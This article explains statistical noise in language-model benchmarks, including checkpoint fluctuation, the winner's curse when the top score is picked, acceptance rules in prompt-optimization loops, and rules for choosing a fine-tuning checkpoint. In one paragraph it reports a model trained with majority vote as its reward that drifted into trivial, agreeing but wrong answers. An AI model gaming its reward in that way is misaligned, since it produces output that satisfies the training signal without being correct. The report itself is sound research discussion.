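Developers can also use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely token. This makes the score nearly repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. If two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the weights can switch the model from one to the other.

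### Fluctuation during training, and random seeds

Benchmark scores keep changing late in training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. A developer can estimate this fluctuation by scoring several neighbouring checkpoints and calculating the standard deviation of their scores.

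*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* shows how misleading a single checkpoint can be. The researchers tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences improves later pretraining. For one 500-million-parameter model, the warm-up appeared to add 2.93 points on the grammar test BLiMP at the last checkpoint, step 10,000. Averaged over six checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 10,000, the effect was −0.28 points, and the warm-up improved the score at only two of the six.

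Across 12 combinations of model size and training data, the single-checkpoint and averaged estimates differed by an average of 1.50 points on BLiMP and 0.54 points on the average of ten other benchmarks.

This fluctuation is noise to a researcher comparing training methods, but a developer choosing a checkpoint wants to know how much of it comes from differences in true accuracy. The developer can estimate this by subtracting the variance caused by measurement noise from the variance of the measured scores. In the example, item and sampling noise alone would give the measured scores of ten equally good siblings a standard deviation of about 1.02 points. Because the siblings' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 1 point, their measured scores should have a standard deviation of about 1.43 points. Subtracting the variances (1.43² − 1.02²) recovers the true variance of about 1.

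About half of the variance in the ten measured scores therefore reflects true differences between the checkpoints. This share is called the reliability ratio, written h². An estimate from ten scores is rough, but if the measured standard deviation were close to 1 point, the developer would have little reason to believe that the checkpoints differ.

Random seeds set the model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Measuring their effect directly requires training the model again. The warm-up study did this with three seeds for one 3-billion-parameter model. The gain on the ten benchmarks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the effect on BLiMP was −0.3, 0.1 and 0.9.

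Heineman and colleagues looked for a way to estimate seed noise with less compute. They trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, then compared the variation in benchmark scores across each set with the variation over the final checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks whose scores varied more over the final checkpoints usually also varied more across initial weights (R² = 0.82) and data orders (R² = 0.86). The last few checkpoints of one run are therefore enough to show which benchmarks are likely to be sensitive to the seed.

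Seed noise matters when the candidates come from separate runs and the developer wants to know which training recipe to reuse. Averaging results over several seeds reduces this noise. Candidates from a single run share the same seeds, so seed noise has little effect on comparisons between them.

### How well signal and noise predict correct decisions

Heineman and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Ai2, wanted a cheap way to tell which benchmarks are useful during development. They compare how far a benchmark spreads models apart with how much one model's score fluctuates:

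- Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models trained with similar computing power, divided by the group's average score.
- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their average.
- The signal-to-noise ratio is signal divided by noise.

They evaluated 465 models on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Their main test, on choosing training data, used models of several sizes trained on 25 collections of text. They checked whether ranking the collections by the benchmark scores of small models, with 60 million to 750 million parameters, gave the same order as ranking them by the scores of models with 1 billion. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of collections that are in the same order in both rankings.

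Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio led to correct decisions more often. The ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy. A benchmark is of little use for comparing models unless the spread between their scores is larger than the fluctuation in each score.

Because siblings differ less, these ratios probably overstate how well the benchmarks would separate them. A developer can calculate the signal from the siblings instead, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores also contains noise. With independent noise, that gap would average about three standard deviations among ten equally good checkpoints, so a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 among ten siblings would be no evidence that they differ.

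Heineman and colleagues also tested ways to improve the ratio, such as averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints. Doing this for both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. For most individual benchmarks the change was less than a point, and for a few it was slightly negative. Averaging also helped predict a run's final ranking from an earlier point in training.

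Another method was to drop subtasks with a low signal-to-noise ratio. MMLU has 57 subjects, and keeping only the 16 with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. For AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, keeping six subtasks raised accuracy by 5 points. Ai2's *Signal and Noise*, a summary for general readers, adds that filtering MMLU also gave a 32% lower error in predicting a larger model's score.

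Faulty questions may be part of the reason. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But a subject can also have a low ratio because the models tested were equally good at it, and that subject may still matter to users. A developer should check that the filtered benchmark still covers the target, and test it on models that were not used in the filtering.

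The largest gains came from changing the measure. Heineman and colleagues replaced the count of right answers with the probability a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length (bits per byte). This score can register small improvements before the model gets any more items right. On a set of mathematics problems, the change raised decision accuracy for models with 150 million parameters from 51% to 90%. Models this small can hardly solve these problems, so counting their right answers gives almost no information. The advantage may be much smaller for a finished assistant, which must produce a right answer itself rather than assign a high probability to one it is given.

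### Merging checkpoints and allowing several attempts

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines a remedy for fluctuation during training with one for random sampling. The first remedy is to average the weights of the last few checkpoints and test the merged model, while training continues from the unmerged weights. If each checkpoint's weights deviate independently from a smooth path, merging N checkpoints divides the variance of those deviations by N. Neighbouring checkpoints are not fully independent, so the real reduction is likely to be smaller.

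For mathematics and coding, they also replace the single attempt with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

Kendall's τ measures stability here by comparing the order of the checkpoints in training with the order of their scores. It is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than all earlier ones and near 0 if scores go up and down at random. The table gives averages over four mathematics and coding benchmarks. Two of the models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

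| Model | One checkpoint, one attempt | Five checkpoints merged | Merged, with pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.635 | 0.786 | 0.799 |
| 4 billion, mixture of experts | 0.640 | 0.705 | 0.779 |
| 8 billion, mixture of experts | 0.652 | 0.733 | 0.808 |

In a separate test, merging four checkpoints raised τ on 13 of 14 benchmarks. Merging twelve was often worse than merging eight, probably because the oldest checkpoints were too far behind.

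A higher τ means that scores rise more smoothly, but not necessarily that they rank models more accurately. If a model got worse for a while, an accurate test would lower τ. Wang and colleagues therefore also checked rankings against later results. They trained 12 small models in different ways, gave them all the same SFT and counted how many of the 66 pairs changed order between the tests before and after SFT. With greedy decoding, half of the pairs changed order, so the scores before SFT predicted the later order no better than chance. With pass@16, only 23% of the pairs changed order.

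Much of that large improvement seems to come from measuring something different, rather than from reducing noise. In another of their comparisons, τ averaged 0.49 across four benchmarks with greedy decoding. Averaging 16 attempts, which reduces sampling noise without changing what the score measures, raised τ only to 0.54, while pass@16 raised it to 0.65.

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16. If it solves the problem in 30% of attempts, the chance is above 99%. Pass@16 therefore mostly measures whether a model can solve a problem at all. That may be the right thing to measure before further training, which can make occasional successes more frequent, but users of a released assistant often get only one attempt. Pass@k also works badly on multiple-choice tests because it rewards guessing. On CMMLU, a Chinese knowledge test, τ fell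 from 0.91 with greedy decoding to 0.30 with pass@4.

A merged model's benchmark score applies to that model, which may be better than any of the checkpoints in it. A developer who wants to rely on the score should release the merged model.

### Prompts, scaffolds and providers

The test set-up includes the prompt wording, the sampling settings, the scaffold (also called the agent harness) and the provider whose servers run the model. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Differences of that size would obscure any true gap between sibling checkpoints.

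Prompts mattered less on a simpler test. The research organisation Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling settings for the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same set-up varied about as much. With so few questions, a single score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

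Epoch AI also tested the same open models through different providers and found that every model's results varied by provider. Some providers cut answers short or rejected requests when traffic was high, and Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment. One provider did not receive the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

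Developers who test their own checkpoints can avoid most of this by using the same prompt, scaffold, software and length limit for all of them, and by rerunning failed requests. The remaining effects are largely common to all the checkpoints and cancel in the comparison, except when a set-up suits one checkpoint better than another. For example, a checkpoint that writes its final answers in a format the grading script misreads will lose points however many items are used. Developers can find such cases by testing a few checkpoints under two or three reasonable set-ups and checking whether the differences between the checkpoints change. Averaging over those set-ups reduces the effect, and reading some of the answers marked wrong may reveal its cause.

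Keeping the set-up fixed from one release to the next is harder. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how Anthropic's published method for SWE-bench Verified changed between models. Anthropic averaged scores over five trials for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7, and it also changed the reasoning settings. OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 problems for several models. A developer who wants to relate past scores to outcomes therefore needs to rerun the old models rather than rely on published scores. Epoch AI publishes the code that defines its tests and plans to record the exact version used for each run, which would make such reruns easier.

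## What happens when the highest score is picked

The checkpoint with the highest of ten benchmark scores usually got there through both ability and luck. Only the ability carries over to new test questions. With a few assumptions, a developer can work out how much of the checkpoint's lead comes from ability and how much of the lead will benefit users.

### How much of the lead is real

In the ten-checkpoint example, true accuracy and the noise that differs between checkpoints each have a standard deviation of about 1 point. The measured scores therefore have a standard deviation of σ = √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 points.

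The highest of K scores tends to lie further above the average as K grows. Let κ be the expected value of the largest of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.16 for forty. The highest of the ten scores is therefore about σκ = 1.41 × 1.54 = 2.2 points above the average on a typical test.

The reliability ratio h², about 0.5 in the example, is also the share of a measured lead that the developer should expect to be real. If the developer plotted true accuracy against measured score for many checkpoints and fitted a straight line, the slope would be h². This is because the noise is unrelated to true accuracy, which makes the slope equal to the true variance divided by the measured variance. In the example, a checkpoint that scores 2 points above average has an expected true accuracy about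 1 point above average.

| | Formula | Ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's measured lead over the average | σκ | 2.2 points |
| Winner's true lead | h²σκ | 1.1 points |
| Overstatement | (1 − h²)σκ | 1.1 points |

If the average checkpoint has an accuracy of 70%, the winner will typically score 72.2% and have a true accuracy of 71.1%. Conversely, the lowest scorer's true accuracy is usually higher than its score.

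Animal breeders have used this calculation for almost a century. The breeder's equation is R = h²S, where S is the selected parents' average lead over the herd and R is their offspring's average lead. If the parents are 10 kg heavier than average and h² is 0.4, the offspring will be about 4 kg heavier. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the equation to language models, with the measured lead as S and the true lead as R.

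### From the benchmark to the target

The developer wants deployment success rather than benchmark accuracy, so the calculation needs one more step. The true lead of h²σκ equals hκ standard deviations of true accuracy, because that standard deviation is hσ. If true accuracy and the target have a correlation of ρ, each standard deviation of true accuracy goes with ρ standard deviations of the target on average. Writing σ_T for the target's standard deviation across checkpoints, the expected gain is

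ρ · σ_T · h · κ

In the example, the gain is 0.5 × 1 × 0.71 × 1.54, or about 0.54 points. Picking the checkpoint with a measured lead of 2.2 points therefore improves results for users by about half a point, compared with releasing one of the ten at random. The formula assumes that luck on the benchmark is unrelated to how users fare.

It also allows a comparison of remedies:

| Change | h² | Measured lead | True lead | Target gain |
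|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| 2,000 items instead of 500 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.69 |
| 40 checkpoints instead of 10 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited items | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| A proxy with ρ = 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 items and ρ = 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.10 |

Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.8 helps users more than adding any number of benchmark items would. But it may be much harder, because a developer needs past outcomes even to estimate ρ.

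Testing 40 checkpoints on 500 items each takes as many answers as testing ten on 2,000 each. Testing 40 gives a slightly larger gain on the target, provided the 30 extra checkpoints vary as much as the first ten. But it overstates the winner's lead by 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 points for the 2,000-item test. A developer who also has to decide whether the winner is good enough to release may well prefer the 2,000-item test.

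### From oil leases to decision analysis

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. Thaler (1988) credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. They published it in 1971 to explain why the industry had earned so little on offshore drilling leases. A lease is worth roughly the same to every company, but each has to estimate how much oil is there, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winning one is usually too high. Thaler suggests demonstrating this by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will probably be below the value of the coins, and the winning bid above it.

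*On Competitive Bidding* later supported the engineers' hypothesis with a formal model. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* identifies two factors that worsen the curse: uncertainty about the prize's value and the number of bidders. In the checkpoint formula, these correspond to the noise and to κ.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. For example, they simulated a choice among three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. The table uses figures from their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), with distance and disappointment both measured in standard deviations of the estimation noise.

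| Distance between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, which is also when it doesn't matter which one is chosen. A badly inflated score therefore doesn't mean that the developer chose badly. Because of a simulation error, the original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a distance of 1, so the disappointment shrinks with distance more slowly than that paper suggested.

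Companies that test product changes on randomly chosen users have the same problem. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the tests often overstate the effects of the changes selected for launch.

### How large the overstatement is in practice

The top score on a public leaderboard is often too high by about as much as the gains that developers announce. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this excess for 14 leaderboards by repeatedly redrawing the test tasks and ranking the models again. It ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was more than 1 point on seven of the leaderboards.

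On SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 entries shared the lead at 79.2%, a score that Xu and colleagues estimate is overstated by 0.9 points. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven gains are too small to take at face value, though they may still be real, since the earlier records were inflated too. Keeping the test tasks private would not help, because the inflation comes from which tasks happen to be in the test.

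When the models are equally good, the overstatement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test items, like the standard error. It falls faster with test length when the models differ, because better models are also more likely to score highest on a longer test. In the ten-checkpoint example, increasing the test from 500 to 2,000 items reduces the overstatement from 1.1 to 0.3 points.

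Hu and Tang checked the formula more directly, but on instructions for a model rather than checkpoints. A language model wrote batches of alternative versions of an instruction, and the researchers scored each version on 600 items. They used some of these items to select the best version in each batch, then measured its lead again on items they had set aside. Across nine combinations of model, task and software, with 8 to 256 selection items, the real share of the lead differed from h² by 0.064 on average. With 16 selection items, between 1% and 51% of the measured lead was real. Because the formula's inputs came from the same data, the check supports the formula but doesn't show how well a developer could forecast the overstatement.

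Another of their experiments resembles choosing from a finished set of checkpoints. MIPROv2, a program that improves instructions automatically, wrote 16 candidate instructions and searched for the one with the best validation score. Hu and Tang ran it with 16 and with 256 validation items. The candidates were almost identical both times, so the results differ mainly because of the validation items. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC) and bank customers' messages into 77 (Banking77). The table shows gains over the starting instruction in points, averaged over five runs.

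| Task and validation items | Gain on the validation items | Gain on 600 held-out items | Overstatement | Overstatement from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| TREC, 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Banking77, 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Banking77, 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

On TREC, where the instructions differed a lot, the larger set doubled the real gain. On Banking77, the instructions barely differed, so there was little to gain from choosing well. With 16 items, MIPROv2 reported a 5-point improvement there for instructions that were slightly worse than the original. The formula does worst on TREC with 16 items, where several instructions often tied for the top score, and a model built on normal distributions doesn't describe ties.

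### Whether the highest score is still the best guess

The checkpoint with the highest score is often still the best guess. Suppose all the scores are equally noisy and the developer knows nothing else that separates the candidates (statisticians call such candidates exchangeable). The best estimate of each checkpoint's true accuracy is then the average score plus h² times the difference between its score and the average. This shrinks every difference by the same factor, so the order stays the same. If ρ is positive, the top scorer is also the best guess for the target.

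**Unequal noise.** This can change the order. Suppose the developer tested checkpoint A on a few items and checkpoint B on many, and that true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 73% | 72% |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| h² | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Best estimate of true accuracy | 70.6% | 71.6% |

B is the better choice despite its lower score. Checkpoints with noisy scores also rank first more often than their quality justifies, so a developer who tests some candidates less thoroughly will tend to pick one of those.

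What the developer knew before the test can also change how checkpoints rank. Suppose checkpoints from the main run average 70% and those from an experimental branch average 68%, with h² at 0.5 in both groups. A branch checkpoint that scores 72% has an estimated accuracy of 68 + 0.5 × 4 = 70%. A main-run checkpoint that scores 71% has an estimated accuracy of 70 + 0.5 × 1 = 70.5%. The developer should therefore prefer the main-run checkpoint despite its lower score, if both averages come from enough earlier checkpoints to be reliable.

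**Correlated candidates.** Sibling checkpoints that answer the same items share much of the luck in their scores, which in the example has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. σ leaves out the shared luck because it can't change which checkpoint scores highest. It can still move the winner's score by several points in either direction, in addition to the overstatement.

True accuracies can be correlated too. Ten checkpoints saved one after another are likely to resemble their neighbours, so they offer less choice than ten spread across a run. A κ of 1.54 is too high for such consecutive checkpoints.

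**Heavy tails.** The formula works badly when a few candidates are far from the rest. Suppose nine checkpoints have true accuracies within a few tenths of a point of each other, and a tenth, broken during training, is 10 points worse. Across all ten, the true differences are much larger than the noise, and h² is about 0.9. But the real choice is among the nine good ones, where h² is below 0.1 and the winner's lead is nearly all luck. Hu and Tang saw a milder version of this. Some of their rewritten instructions were disastrous, and where such extreme effects were common, h² made the scores look more reliable than they were. Using the actual distribution of effects instead of a normal one cut the average error of their check from 0.064 to 0.034.

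A single very high score is harder to interpret. The developer should shrink it less than h² suggests if training occasionally produces an outstanding checkpoint, and more if the grading script occasionally marks wrong answers right. The developer can usually tell which happened by reading some of the answers.

### Keeping a change only if it scores better

Many developers select checkpoints repeatedly. They train the current checkpoint further, compare the new versions with it, and replace it with the best one if that scores higher, often using the same selection set each time. Hu and Tang studied this process, again with instructions. In each round, they gave a model its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and it wrote four new versions. The best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection set. Their figures don't apply directly to checkpoints, because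 the model's weights never changed and rewriting a one-sentence instruction can change accuracy by many more points than the gap between most sibling checkpoints.

After the first round, most rewrites made performance worse. Only 4% to 39% improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average effect was negative in every case.

When most changes do harm, benchmark scores overstate the gains from accepted changes by more than the plain formula gives. Suppose a developer compares a new checkpoint with the current one on 500 items, the difference has a standard error of 1.45 points, and the new checkpoint is truly 1.45 points worse. It will appear better only if luck adds more than 1.45 points, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases luck adds 2.2 points on average (1.53 standard errors), so the developer records an average gain of about 0.8 points for a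 change that lost 1.45. The plain formula gives an overstatement of zero here, because κ is zero with only one candidate.

Hu and Tang compared both calculations with 72 changes that their loops accepted in the first round, when no earlier decision had used the selection set. They took the typical size of real effects from a separate pilot study.

| Selection items | Observed overstatement | Plain formula | Formula for accepted changes |
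|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The near-perfect match with 16 items is partly a coincidence, since the errors in single settings ran to several points and happened to cancel.

Reusing the selection set also causes what Hu and Tang call lock-in. An instruction that won partly by luck on 16 items keeps its inflated score for as long as the loop uses the same 16, and later candidates must beat that score. If the score is 5 points too high, a rewrite that is truly 3 points better will look 2 points worse on average, unless it benefits from the same luck.

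Their results fit this account but don't prove it. With 16 items, the current instruction's score was inflated by 7.6 points in the first three rounds and by 13.6 points after round ten. Changes accepted against a previously selected instruction were overstated by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 points calculated for fresh items. Both results would follow if the current version's lucky score made it harder for later candidates to beat.

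Lock-in may even be useful when most changes do harm. In a small experiment by Hu and Tang, with 64 items and three runs of each kind, loops that drew new selection items every round accepted twice as many changes as loops that kept the same items. However, their final instructions gained only 14.4 points on held-out items, compared with 21.3 for the loops that kept the same items. With so few runs this is weak evidence, but it gives developers a reason not to assume that drawing new items every round leads to a better checkpoint.

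### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If accepted changes are overstated, a natural response is to demand a larger measured gain. The best threshold depends on how good the proposed changes usually are. Let μ be the average true effect of a change, s the standard deviation of the true effects and e the standard deviation of the noise in a measured gain. If candidates' errors are independent, the rule that maximises the expected improvement in one round is to accept the best candidate only if its measured gain exceeds

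−μe² / s²

Suppose further training lowers the true score by 1 point on average (μ = −1), and the standard deviation of the true change (s) is also 1 point. With 500 items, the standard error of the measured change (e) is 1.45 points, and the new checkpoint should be picked only if it leads by at least 2.1 points. With 2,000 items, a lead of 0.5 points is enough. Accepting any positive gain is the best rule only if the average true change is zero.

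Hu and Tang tested four rules:

- Greedy acceptance keeps the best candidate if it scores higher than the current version at all.
- McNemar's test looks only at items that one version got right and the other got wrong, and requires the candidate's advantage on them to be significant at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and requires it to win on the other half as well.
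- The Bayes gate uses a pilot study to estimate μ and s, and accepts a candidate only if its estimated true gain is positive. It also requires a positive measured gain.

The stricter rules helped on single decisions with 16 fresh items. The average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average Bayes gate decision raised it by 0.28. The gate did better mostly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the greedy rule. More than half of the changes it accepted still lowered accuracy. With 128 items, the two rules performed almost equally well.

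The advantage disappeared over whole runs. Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses and design in advance, then ran each rule eight times in four settings. GSM8K is the school mathematics test mentioned earlier, and the numbers are final gains in points on 600 held-out items.

| Rule and selection items | TREC, 1.5-billion model | TREC, 7-billion model | Banking77, 1.5-billion model | GSM8K, 1.5-billion model |
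|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 16 | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| McNemar, 16 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm, 16 | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Bayes gate, 16 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |
| Greedy, 256 | 24.2 | 20.4 | −0.5 | 3.1 |

Across the four settings, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the results make a sizeable benefit from either method unlikely. McNemar's test did badly on TREC because it rejected real improvements. The first rewrites there often helped a lot, but the test accepted only one change in eight runs of the larger model. Lock-in may also help explain these results, since it already makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks.

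Enlarging the selection set from 16 to 256 items improved results on TREC more than any rule did, but it took 16 times as much evaluation. It also made the loops' own scores much more reliable. Their final scores on the selection set were 1 to 5 points above held-out accuracy with 256 items, compared with 13 to 20 points above with 16.

Loops that began with a good instruction are a closer parallel to refining a strong checkpoint. Hu and Tang ran eight of these for each task and selection-set size, using a newer 4-billion-parameter model. With 16 items in the selection set, the average reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 items, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the held-out gain was 4.6.

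A larger selection set is not always worth the extra evaluations, which could be used to try more candidates instead. GEPA, another program for improving instructions, keeps a growing pool of them and returns the one with the best validation score. Given the same number of evaluations on TREC, it built a pool of 91 candidates with 16 validation items and only nine with 256. The real gains were nearly equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, but the reported gains were 45 points with 16 items and 17 with 256.

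## Choosing a checkpoint from a finished training run

The simplest rule for choosing a checkpoint is to keep the last one, which requires no scores. Any other rule requires extra evaluation, so it should pick a better checkpoint often enough to justify the extra work. Researchers have yet to show that the usual rules do this in short supervised fine-tuning runs. Long reinforcement learning runs are different because the last checkpoint can be far worse than an earlier one.

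### Five rules

| Rule | What the developer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last checkpoint | Nothing | The model got worse late in training |
| Lowest validation loss | Held-out questions with full reference answers | Loss and correctness move apart |
| Highest accuracy on generated answers | Held-out questions with gradable answers, and an answer from every checkpoint | A lucky checkpoint wins |
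| Most agreement with the other checkpoints | Held-out questions without answers, and an answer from every checkpoint | The checkpoints share the same mistakes |
| Stop early | A score at regular points during training | The run ends before its best checkpoint |

Validation loss depends on the probability p that a checkpoint gives to each token of a reference answer, given the question and the earlier tokens of that answer. With N tokens in all the reference answers together,

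loss = −(1/N) × sum of log p

Loss is computed from the probabilities a checkpoint assigns to the tokens of a reference solution, without having it generate an answer. If training shifts probability toward a different but equally correct solution, the loss rises while accuracy stays the same. A few unlikely tokens can also dominate the average, because a token with a probability of 0.001 adds about ten times as much to the sum as one with a probability of 0.5.

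Under the accuracy rule, each checkpoint answers every question, usually with greedy decoding, and a script compares the answers with the correct ones. Accuracy is closer to what users want, but right-or-wrong marks on a small set of questions are noisy.

The agreement rule replaces the correct answers with a vote. For each question, the developer finds the most common answer among the checkpoints. If six of ten checkpoints answer 12, two answer 15 and two answer 9, the rule treats 12 as correct. A checkpoint's score is the share of questions on which it gives the most common answer. This works when the checkpoints make different mistakes, but if most of them make the same mistake, the rule counts it as correct and gives those checkpoints credit for it.

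*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case in which agreement was misleading. A model trained with majority vote as the reward, one of the paper's comparison methods, ended up giving trivial answers that nearly always agreed and were almost never right. Training on agreement is riskier than only using it to choose a checkpoint, but if many checkpoints from such a run were among the candidates, the agreement rule would probably pick one of them.

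### The rules compared after supervised fine-tuning

Chang, Zhang and Wu compare four of these rules in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their main analysis covers 60 mathematics training runs ("trajectories") in 19 configurations, each a combination of model, task, training method and run length. Most configurations had three runs with different seeds. The models had 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. For each run, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end of the run, which gave 10, 11 or 31 candidates each.

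They chose checkpoints on validation sets of 32 to about 310 examples, then scored the chosen checkpoints on separate test items, either 1,319 questions from GSM8K or 500 from MATH, a harder collection. For each validation size below the maximum, they averaged results over 200 random subsets so that the result didn't depend on one lucky subset. They also averaged the test results of checkpoints that tied on validation.

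The table shows test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets where they matter most.

| Rule | Gain over the last checkpoint, 32 examples | Gain over the last checkpoint, about 310 examples | Improvement from the extra examples | Lead over the loss rule, about 310 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | −0.31 | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.32 (+0.10 to +0.56) | +0.71 (+0.25 to +1.22) |
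| Most agreement | −0.14 | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.29 (+0.11 to +0.50) | +0.85 (+0.36 to +1.40) |
| Lowest loss | −0.75 | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | +0.05 (−0.05 to +0.14) | |

The accuracy rule improved with more data and clearly beat the loss rule, but it did no better on average than keeping the last checkpoint. A developer who compared it only with the loss rule would conclude that it was worth the effort.

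Extra examples barely helped the loss rule, which suggests that noise was not its main problem. The rule seems to have ranked the checkpoints by a somewhat different quality. Cutting off long reference answers doesn't explain the problem either. Chang and colleagues calculated the loss on the first 512 tokens of each example, but in each of the 60 runs, the rule picked the same checkpoint when they used complete answers.

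The agreement rule did at least as well as the accuracy rule here, without using any correct answers. That makes it attractive for tasks where people would otherwise have to write the correct answers, although a developer still has to generate an answer from every checkpoint for every question.

### A replication, and a larger validation set

The mathematics comparison was a reanalysis of existing runs, so Chang and colleagues fixed a design in advance and trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, in four configurations. They used up to 1,024 validation questions and 4,000 test questions, and made every choice before scoring any checkpoint on the test questions.

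| Rule | Improvement from 32 to 1,024 questions | Lead over the loss rule | Gain over the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | +0.87 | +1.05 | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Most agreement | +0.27 | +1.08 | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |

The pattern was the same as in mathematics. This result is stronger evidence than another reanalysis, because the researchers could not adjust the design after seeing the results.

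They also retested 12 of the GSM8K runs on a new set of 1,024 validation questions, each from a different original problem. The original sets contained several rewordings of some problems, so about 310 examples covered fewer than 250 distinct problems. Using all 1,024 new questions instead of 32 improved the accuracy rule's result by 0.40 points. The rule's gain over the last checkpoint was 0.35 points, with an interval from −0.36 to +1.34.

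### A wide spread with little to gain

Across a wider group of 75 runs, including some on commonsense questions, the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points. The last checkpoint was rarely near the bottom, so a good selection rule had less room to improve on it. On average, the best checkpoint on the test scored only 0.97 points higher than the last one, and part of that lead was luck.

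To measure how much of the chosen checkpoint's advantage over the last one was luck, Chang and colleagues split the test items in half 200 times. Each time, they chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves.

| Rule | Gain over the last checkpoint, same half | Gain over the last checkpoint, other half |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | +1.33 | +0.05 |
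| Most agreement | +0.28 | −0.03 |

Almost all of the apparent gain from the accuracy rule disappeared on new items. Choosing by agreement gave a smaller false gain, probably because it didn't use the correct answers. Some false gain remained because the votes came from the same questions.

### Why an unresolved gain is not proof of no gain

An interval from −0.33 to +0.35 includes zero, but also gains that some developers would want. It makes an average gain well above 0.35 points unlikely in settings like these. In the ten-checkpoint example, a 0.35-point gain in true benchmark accuracy would raise expected deployment success by less than 0.2 points, so most developers could probably ignore it. A developer who wants to show that choosing is pointless should decide in advance what gain is too small to matter, then check that the whole interval lies below it.

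The interval also understates the uncertainty because it covers only variation across configurations. A separate calculation for variation across test questions gives a range of −0.27 to +0.30, and combining both sources would widen the interval. If the accuracy rule really gained 0.15 points on average, the study would need about five times as many configurations for a typical interval to exclude zero.

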